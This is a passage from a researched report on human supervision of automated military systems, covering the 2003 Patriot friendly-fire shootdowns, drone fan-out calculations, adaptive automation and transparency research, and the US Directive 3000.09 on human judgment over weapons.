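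The inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, it faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain. A US Department of Defense memorandum ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, whose forces had shot down the airliner, so his judgements about blame carry less weight than the recorded data.

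### Patriot's two modes

The Vincennes crew misread accurate data from the ship's computer. In both Patriot cases, the system wrongly reported an enemy missile, and the soldiers accepted the report.

The Army calls Patriot's approval mode semi-automatic and its veto mode automatic. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, writes in *Patriot Wars* that an engineer at the main contractor told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard. This American defence against nuclear missiles was briefly in service in the 1970s and was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft.

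Hawley called the automatic logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. It also gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using its automatic mode. From 1988, upgrades gave the system a limited ability to stop ballistic missiles, and crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley thought the apparent success made the Army complacent.

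Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from a cabin on a truck. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. The computer compares an object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, with stored criteria and displays a symbol for the type of threat. A crew that doubts the symbol can query the IFF again, ask the battalion or call up more data on the object, such as its speed, but each of these takes time.

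### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. Late on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just started to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly at them. They queried the object's IFF and got no reply. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

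The inquiry found several contributory causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, covering types from all over the world rather than only those Iraq had, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The airmen could use the procedures for returning without IFF only if they knew it had failed. Their route home also took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

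The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through another battery. It had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The soldiers therefore had very little outside information to check the computer's classification against.

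The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system. Neither source states when its count begins, so the figures may measure different periods. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile.

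Central Command's own investigation reached a milder conclusion, attributing the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF and finding that the soldiers had followed their rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the soldiers had followed the rules, but considered the rules a contributory cause because they did not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

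### The F/A-18

In December 2004, Central Command released a summary of its investigation into the second loss. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on 2 April 2003, returning to their carrier. One Patriot battery mistook an aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which recorded the same error. Seconds later, a second battery also detected what it thought was a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more credible. The second battery launched two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

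According to Hawley, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but left the computers in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the missile appeared on 2 April, an officer at the command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, and the computer fired as soon as one was ready. Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the computer would fire.

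In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have prepared the launchers. The standby rule was supposed to restore human approval, but the command that gave approval sounded like an order to prepare. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a 2004 news story copied on NBC News Clone, also cites a finding that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but gives no further detail.

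Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command described a misidentified aircraft, while Hawley describes a false track created by electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that uses its own seeker as it approaches the target. By Hawley's account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the nearby F/A-18.

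In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) gives a third version, based partly on unnamed sources. Riggs was a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion but left the battery before the shootdown. His sources said the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery, and that the missiles launched before anyone could open the data page showing the target's speed. They also said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. If so, investigators may never be able to determine which account is correct.

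After the launch, someone could still have aborted the missiles. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command post for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the soldiers had done what their training taught. Navy officials told White's father that the missiles had reached the aircraft less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

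### What the automatic mode achieved

The system that caused the two losses was otherwise doing its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the batteries did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were going to land.

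Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. The evidence of success is much stronger for 2003 than for 1991. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute about the 1991 results, and a copy of an NBC story cites a congressional estimate that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. Even a poor interception rate does not show that people could have done better by hand. Riggs described soldiers as having minutes at most, and perhaps seconds, to stop missiles that flew at up to three times the speed of sound.

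Manual approval also created a risk in 2003. After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required its specific approval for every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively disabled Patriot against ballistic missiles, which would often arrive before a battery could get permission to fire. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule's effect was never tested. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo, because operators who supervise each launch too closely could become overwhelmed.

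In 2003, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate per sortie meant that a large share of Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while American Patriot units engaged enemy missiles only nine times. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18 percent of the American units' 11 engagements. To bring that share below 1 percent with so few enemy missiles, the system would have needed an error rate of less than one in about 450,000 sorties.

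Human checks could in principle make up the difference, but they would have to stop more than 95 percent of the remaining wrongful launches. If Patriot crews had caught 67 percent of the errors that led to shootdowns, as the Naval Research Laboratory's participants did with false alarms, expected losses would have fallen from two to about 0.7. This rough comparison suggests that both classification and checking had to improve.

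### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the classified inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

Their explanation began with what they called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated functions without working out what tasks this left for operators, whether people could do those tasks, how to train them, or how the tasks would affect the reliability of the crew and computer together. As engineers added features over 25 years, operators gradually became supervisors, but the Army kept choosing, training and testing them much as before.

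Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army's culture instead emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told units in Kuwait.

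Patriot training was limited and concentrated on routine drills, such as setting up the equipment. Crews who did these well seemed ready for combat but had little practice in judging doubtful radar tracks. Under the personnel rules, inexperienced soldiers also filled key positions and moved on before they became expert. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if its rules require human control.

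Patriot's developers had assumed that automation would lower training requirements. Hawley found, as Bainbridge had argued, that operators needed to know more, because they had to understand how the computer reached its classifications and when it was likely to be wrong.

Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the war, a member of the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself is the source for this praise, and he admits that his field predicts the kinds of error much better than their timing or number. His causal model fits the evidence well, but it rests on only two shootdowns. Without a comparison group of crews that had the same equipment and longer training, Hawley cannot show how much each cause contributed.

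### What changed

The Defense Science Board gave more attention than Hawley did to the wider air-defence network. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, naval systems and airborne radar did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its third concern was that the battery's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

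The board recommended repairing the IFF, improving the shared picture of the air battle and giving operators more oversight and control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley quotes a further recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises. The British inquiry recommended closer airspace coordination, and the commander who reviewed it wanted an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

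In 2006 the Army tested new software and a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it had accepted that two people in a cabin could no longer run engagements alone. Crews in the test still shot at simulated friendly aircraft too often and repeated many of the wartime errors. Hawley partly blamed poor preparation. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not properly show whether the new arrangement worked.

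By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight to launch decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considered these changes incomplete. Training was not much longer, most of the changes were additions to old courses, and soldiers still rotated out of their jobs before they were proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. He also objected that official policy had long required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, so having a person at the console could be enough to meet the requirement.

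### Trust, skill and other causes

The Patriot shootdowns support part of Muir's theory, since crews relied heavily on automation they considered competent. But Muir expected trust to grow from what operators observed, and the Army had told these crews to trust the system. Their own observations should have made them more cautious. Riggs watched the battalion struggle with false tracks for weeks before the invasion. But according to his sources, the symbol on 2 April did not look like any of those false tracks, and knowing what they usually looked like may have made this one more convincing.

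Trust then fell sharply, as Muir predicted. Riggs's sources said that the next day the battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the crew did not fire because they no longer trusted the system. They were probably right, because the sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft. But a crew that ignored every missile symbol would also have ignored a real missile.

Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to the few seconds in which a Patriot crew had to judge the computer's classification. The crew had been monitoring the system rather than identifying aircraft themselves, and their training had not given them the skill to question it. Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem plausibly describe what happened, but they do not explain the Tornado's failed IFF, the missing codes or the communications equipment that had not arrived. A more skilled crew might have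 waited longer, but they still would have received no IFF reply from the aircraft.

The Vincennes fits the theory less well. Hawley lists it among the incidents that should have warned Patriot's developers, but its crew were overloaded rather than idle, and they did not defer to the computer's classification. They believed a misdirected IFF reading and one another's reports over altitude data they could have checked. Better calibrated trust in Aegis would have helped only if someone had looked at that data.

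In both the Vincennes and F/A-18 cases, people also treated agreement as independent confirmation. Three other Vincennes crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. If two detectors each raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in 1 of 10,000 cases. When errors have a shared cause, such as the same interference or shouted report, both can be wrong up to 1 percent of the time.

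A second observer is more useful when the first hasn't influenced them and they have time to examine the data. The crew of another Patriot battery, about 100 miles south of White's position, saw the symbol for his wingman's F/A-18 change to a missile and were ordered to launch. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's officers had more time because they were farther from the front, and they held fire after examining the flight data. A similar check came too late in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a track that others had treated as a cruise missile.

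## One supervisor, many vehicles, 2000 to 2021

In the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, several people supervised a single air-defence system. During the 2000s, the US armed forces set out to reverse this ratio and have one person supervise several uncrewed vehicles.

The Army's version was Future Combat Systems, a programme to link new crewed vehicles, drones and ground robots through one network. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, expected the robots to extend what crewed units could do and to save lives. Soldiers at every level of command would control them, rather than a few specialists, and some would do so on the move and under fire. These soldiers would still have to answer the radio and watch for attackers. Early modelling and simulation suggested that such duties would make it hard to supervise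 even one robot. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, but research on the problem continued.

Drone programmes had a staffing problem. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes how a plan for 20 continuous drone patrols grew into a demand for 85. Each patrol could need 170 people to support it. Small drones often took two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The board thought that existing software would let one part-time operator handle several small drones.

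### Ten problems with four causes

In the mid-2000s, Cummings and colleagues listed ten supervisory-control problems they expected in network-centric operations. The problems overlap, and most have one of four causes: limited attention, a poor division of work between person and computer, errors of judgement, and confusion among several people.

Information overload, complexity and attention allocation are all problems because operators have limited attention. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time, settled on wrong explanations and ignored readings that did not fit. Complexity grows with the number of vehicles, the links between them and the variety of things they do. Displays meant to reduce complexity can add to it. In one set of command-and-control studies, operators preferred realistic three-dimensional icons but did better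 with flat symbols. Allocating attention means deciding which vehicle to look at next and when to stop waiting for better information. Moray and colleagues found in 1991 that people who knew the best scheduling rule could not follow it under enough time pressure.

Two more problems are choosing a level of automation and deciding whether it should change during a mission. Cummings tested two displays for assigning missiles to targets. Military users found that the less automated one gave them too much work, while the more automated one left out details they needed to understand the problem.

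Decision biases and misplaced trust are errors of judgement. Under time pressure, people tend to keep their first guess and discount later evidence. They can also distrust a machine before using it. In a survey of Air Force and Air National Guard pilots, most did not want drones operating near friendly ground troops. Whether this was disuse depends on how good the drones were. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of many experiments in which aids less than about 70 percent reliable were worse than no aid.

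The last three problems arise when several people share the work: coordinating a team, monitoring the operators, and keeping someone accountable. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but then told the fighters that no flights should be there. The second fighter pilot supported the identification even though he was unsure of it.

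Monitoring an operator is difficult because the work is mostly mental. An officer can see someone typing and looking at a screen, but not whether that person understands the situation. Accountability weakens when people share a task, and Cummings and colleagues suspect that operators treat the computer as one more member of the group. In a flight simulation experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants who had to justify their performance showed less automation bias, which suggests a partial remedy.

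### Calculating fan-out

Limited attention is the easiest of these causes to turn into a number. Suppose an operator spends two minutes giving a drone a route, and the drone then flies for ten minutes before it needs help. The ten minutes are the neglect time, N, and the two minutes are the interaction time, I. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator has time to help 10 ÷ 2 = 5 others. Counting the first drone as well:

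fan-out = N ÷ I + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

An operator with six drones is busy every minute, and the schedule works only if the drones need help one after another. If two need it together, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell later added waiting time, W, to the equation. With a wait of three minutes:

fan-out = N ÷ (I + W) + 1 = 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3

Three is the right answer only if the operator spends the three-minute wait working out where the drone is and what has changed. Each drone then takes five minutes of attention in a 15-minute cycle, so one person can handle at most three. If the drone is instead queuing while the operator helps others, the wait adds nothing to the operator's work. The operator could then handle more than three drones, although each would lose three minutes in every 15.

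Queuing time also depends on the number of drones, so a designer cannot choose it separately. The table gives averages for an operator who helps one drone at a time, if both times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around the same averages of ten and two minutes.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention | Drones flying unaided, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
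| 3 | 47 percent | 0.8 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81 percent | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93 percent | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 |
| 12 | almost 100 percent | 12.1 minutes | 5.0 |

With six drones, the average wait is close to the three minutes in the example. Doubling the number to 12 adds only one working drone on average and makes the wait more than four times as long. A surveillance drone can circle for 12 minutes, but a drone that needs permission to avoid a missile cannot wait that long.

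Olsen and Wood's 2004 equation calculates fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, by dividing activity time, during which a robot is working, by interaction time, during which the person is instructing it. If a drone needs two minutes of instructions and then works alone for ten, its fan-out depends on whether it can work while it receives them. If it can, its activity time is 12 minutes and its fan-out is six. If it has to stop, its activity time is ten minutes and its fan-out is five. Published fan-outs are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted the time in the same way.

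### What the simulators showed

Chen and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people supervised different numbers of simulated vehicles.

| Task | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for targets with the most autonomous robots | 18 available | Fan-out of up to 9 in open surroundings and 5 in cluttered ones |
| Inspecting sites with ground robots | 2, 4 or 8 | More inspections with 4 than with 2, but no further gain with 8 |
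| Searching for victims with robots | 4, 8 or 12 | Most victims found with 8 |
| Redirecting missiles in flight | 8, 12 or 16 | Performance fell at 16 |
| Choosing targets for drones | 4, 6 or 8 | Slightly worse on the main task with more drones; much worse on a second monitoring task with 8 |

Extra vehicles helped less and less in these experiments, as the queuing calculation predicts. In the inspection task, going from two robots to four more than doubled the average time a robot spent waiting, and participants had trouble keeping more than two active at once. The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on the task. A missile in flight needs only an occasional new target, while the people searching for victims had to set routes and point cameras. In the last experiment, the number of targets affected workload more than the number of drones did, presumably because each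 target needed a decision. A fan-out measured with few targets will therefore be too high for a battle with many.

The equation also assumes that the operator knows when a vehicle needs help. In 2006, Chadwick had people supervise one, two or four ground robots. The robots sometimes worked correctly but did the wrong thing for the circumstances, such as following a poor route. They could not detect these errors, so the operator had to, and the limits of attention showed most clearly in this task. A vehicle that follows the wrong route without raising an alarm seems to need no help, so a high measured neglect time can hide failures.

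Approving attacks takes attention too. A model that Miller published in 2004 predicted that 13 drones would overload an operator whose only job was to authorise weapon release. Letting the drones act unless the operator vetoes them should save time, but experiments have had mixed results. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that requiring approval gave the best mission results with up to four drones, but in 2004 they found that it had no significant advantage. Cummings and Mitchell tested people with four drones in 2006. When plans changed often, those who had to approve actions performed worst, apparently because they were overloaded. Those who could only veto actions destroyed more targets by mistake than people with less automation did. A force that replaces approval with a veto so that each operator can supervise more drones may therefore carry out more wrongful attacks.

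### Automating information before decisions

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also advised how far to automate each stage of their four-stage model. They thought computers could do nearly all the gathering and analysis of information, especially if the software was highly reliable. For decisions that risk lives, they recommended a moderate level of automation, with a person making the final choice.

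Rovira and colleagues tested this advice in a battle simulation that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. An information aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Of three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one gave the best three, and one gave only the best. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

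When the aids were right, the decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and they also sped up decisions. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids, especially those that were usually right. The information aid's errors did not have this effect, although Chen and colleagues report that they also did harm when the aid was only 60 percent reliable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think that people with an information aid keep weighing the options themselves, while people given a recommendation may stop looking for other options.

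The experiment supports the advice only if the errors do more harm than the correct recommendations do good. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time gives four good recommendations for each bad one. It improves decisions overall if each good recommendation adds more than a quarter of what a bad one takes away. If a bad recommendation can lead to an attack on friendly troops, a designer may reasonably reject an aid that improves decisions on average.

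Information and decisions are also harder to separate in air defence than in this simulation. Under this advice, the analysis that labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile could be almost fully automated, but once the Patriot crew accepted that label, they had little left to decide.

### Changing the division of work during a mission

Adaptive automation takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returns them when the load falls. The trigger can be an event such as an incoming missile, a model's prediction, a drop in the operator's performance, a physical sign such as brain activity, or a combination of these.

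Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which participants identified targets in a drone's video, steered a ground robot around obstacles and answered messages. Participants also reported when symbols moved on a map, a measure of their situation awareness. One group did everything manually. For another, software took over target identification at a fixed point in the mission. For the third, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. This third group then noticed the most changes, and the manual group noticed the fewest. Both automated groups rated their workload lower than the manual group did.

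Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers an aid for planning descents. The controllers' pupils and heart rates indicated less mental effort when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

The choice of trigger remains a weakness. Measuring performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which is too slow for an operator with 15 seconds to veto a launch. Physical signs change faster but are noisy and differ from person to person. Cummings and colleagues cite a laboratory system that combined 43 physical measurements and judged the operator's state correctly just over 85 percent of the time, but they did not think such systems were ready for operational use. Chen and colleagues reviewed three studies of physical triggers and found that none showed an advantage over automation that stayed the same.

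Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that operators might be unable to predict what an adaptive system would do. An overloaded operator would also have to keep track of which tasks the computer had taken. The alternative, letting the operator decide when to switch, adds work, as in the flexible automation that Hawley examined in 1994. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested letting operators set the conditions for switching before a mission, as pilots could with an experimental Army helicopter assistant that had passed flight tests. The three researchers also wanted early systems to require permission before taking over, or to announce the change and allow a veto. Only emergency measures to protect the crew would go ahead without permission.

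### Showing what the computer is doing

Another remedy gives the operator more information about the software without changing how the two divide the work. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed three levels of information about an agent, meaning software that pursues a goal with some independence, based on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions; level 2 covers its reasoning and constraints; and level 3 covers the results it predicts and how uncertain they are.

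If a drone proposes a new route, for example, level 1 shows the route on a map. Level 2 might show that the route avoids a radar but uses more fuel, and level 3 might show that the drone has a 70 percent chance of arriving before the target moves. An operator with little time may need only the route and its likely result. Chen, Procci and colleagues did not expect this information to always raise trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

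Their report presents a model and some designs, but Chen and colleagues had already reviewed experiments with similar displays. Furukawa and Parasuraman found that people caught more of an automated system's errors with a display that combined readings into a visible pattern, even though they spent less time looking at it. In another experiment, a display of the automation's planned actions helped people predict its behaviour. Drivers who could see the limits of their cruise control relied on it more appropriately.

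Other displays did not help. Cummings and colleagues built an aid that warned people operating four drones when several would need attention at once, but showing the bottleneck without suggesting a solution was no better than showing nothing. The written explanation in Patton and colleagues' naval experiment also made little difference. These results favour displays that people can take in at a glance or act on directly. Reading an explanation also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to a two-minute interaction, the fan-out in the earlier example falls from six to five.

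### Practice in manual control

An operator who can see that a drone is failing may still be unable to fly it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual work. Manzey's group recommended medium levels of automation wherever operators need to keep their manual skills.

Short periods of manual control can also keep people attentive. In a 90-minute flight simulation in 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues had some participants briefly perform an automated task manually partway through. Afterwards, these participants monitored the instruments better than those whose task had stayed automated. The experiment was too short to show whether such practice prevents skills from fading over months.

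This remedy conflicts with supervising many vehicles. An operator who flew each of six drones by hand for ten minutes an hour would have no time for anything else. Most practice would therefore have to be on a simulator, or with one drone while a colleague watched the others. Training can also teach people when to take over. Beck and colleagues found that combining performance feedback with scenario training made people less likely to misjudge whether an aid was better, and less likely to refuse an aid they knew was better.

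### The dispute over levels of autonomy

By 2012, several parts of the US military had paid for studies that defined "levels of autonomy" and used them to plan new vehicles. The Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to abandon the practice, which it called counter-productive. Many of the plans drew on Sheridan's scale from the 1970s, which the board thought the planners had misunderstood. Sheridan had described how a person and a computer might share work at a given moment, but the planners had treated his descriptions as successive stages of development for engineers to work through.

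The board objected that no single level can describe a mission, because the division of work can differ between functions and change between take-off, search and attack. Engineers who aim for a higher level concentrate on the computer and neglect the displays and tools that people need to work with it. The board said this produced brittle systems that needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

The board proposed that designers examine three aspects of each design instead of using levels: which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander; how the division of work changes over the mission; and what trade-offs the design involves, such as between a plan that is best for expected conditions and one that can cope with a surprise.

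The board wanted more attention to collaboration between people and computers, but it did not reject supervisory control. It insisted that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". The board's criticism also applied more to planners than to researchers. Parasuraman and colleagues had already given each stage of work its own level of automation in 2000, and adaptive automation changes the level during a mission.

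The proposal had some influence. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a Pentagon briefing by Bornstein (2015), repeated the board's definition of autonomy and its framework. Levels also remained in use, perhaps because they address a narrower question, such as whether a drone will fire if nobody presses a button. The board's framework helps designers decide what to examine, but a commander cannot use it to answer that question.

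### Teammate or tool

Researchers who favoured collaboration increasingly described the computer as a member of a team. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review that a committee completed in 2021 for the Air Force Research Laboratory, makes the fullest case for this view. It defines a team by the interdependence of its members. An AI system could count as a teammate if it takes on a role, notices when a colleague needs help and changes its own work in response. A map is not a teammate, because it does not adjust to what the soldier relying on it is doing. The committee argued that members of a team can adapt and back each other up in ways that separate individuals cannot, and that coordination matters more as machines become more capable.

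There was some evidence that a software go-between could help people explore with remote robots. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Stubbs and colleagues in which some participants worked with software that supervised the less capable robots and helped with planning. These participants made more accurate plans, replanned less often and understood better what the robots could do than those without the software.

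The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that calling a machine a teammate could mislead users about its abilities. He preferred terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. The committee conceded that existing AI systems fell well short of being good teammates, but thought the standard was a useful goal for designers. It pointed out that soldiers already work with animals, and that members of a team need not have equal authority. It thought people should be in charge because they are legally and morally responsible and because they perform better when engaged.

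Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. The National Academies committee thought a human-AI team would outperform a person or an AI system working alone only if people could predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its advice and control it in time. People need the same things to supervise an automated system well. The committee also wrote that people had misread "supervisory control" as a conflict between human and machine. Tsamados et al. (2024) disagree more fundamentally. They argue, with examples from defence, that control is better understood as something several agents produce together than as the work of a human supervisor alone.

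Even on that view, someone has to notice when a member of the team is wrong, as the 1994 helicopter shootdown showed for human teams. Watching a teammate and talking to it also take time. In the earlier example, a drone that discusses its plans might need three minutes of the operator's attention instead of two. It would then have to fly unaided for 15 minutes instead of ten to keep the fan-out at six. Stubbs's participants replanned less often, so better communication may sometimes save as much time as it takes. The committee found no model that could predict when it would, and asked for research to build one.

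## Rules that require human judgment over weapons, 2012 to 2026

Governments have to decide how much human judgment to require before a weapon fires. In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that automate only some tasks, such as tracking, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

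In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, described the revision as the first major update. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review of new weapons, but no major new limits on developing them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

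### Who selects the target

The central clause of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Because the clause names commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come hours before an engagement, when a commander decides where to switch a weapon on and for how long.

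It does define several types of weapon, mainly by who selects the target. Some types need a senior review, in which two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Must an operator be able to stop it? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
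| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Not part of the definition | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous, defending a staffed base, a crewed vehicle or a deployed drone against equipment | The weapon | Yes | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous, for other uses | The weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous without operator supervision | The weapon | Not part of the definition | Yes |

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon must also let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The imaginary air-defence battery is operator-supervised in its veto mode. A semi-autonomous weapon can also fire without approval for each shot. Its operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and let the weapon time its own fire.

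Every weapon under the directive must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. This rule guards against a weapon that leaves its intended area or operates for too long. It would not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled hostile inside the permitted area, because the weapon would still be within those limits.

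The exemption for defensive weapons applies to bases and crewed vehicles only when the attack is time-critical or large enough that it could saturate the defence. The exemption makes sense because a crew working by hand cannot stop a ballistic missile in time, but it could also allow a new system much like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, to reach the field without senior review. It also covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a crewed aircraft does, and the danger in air defence is that the computer will mistake one for the other.

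Senior review may not be much of an obstacle. In a 2019 report cited by Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

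### Screens, training and tests

Weapons that do not need senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, several of which address problems that Bainbridge and Hawley described. The display must show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and it must give feedback on the system's status. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An officer needed this kind of information in 2003 when ordering a Patriot battery's launchers to ready, perhaps without realising that the computer would then fire.

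The armed services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and can exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the automation's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Hawley found that Patriot crews lacked this knowledge.

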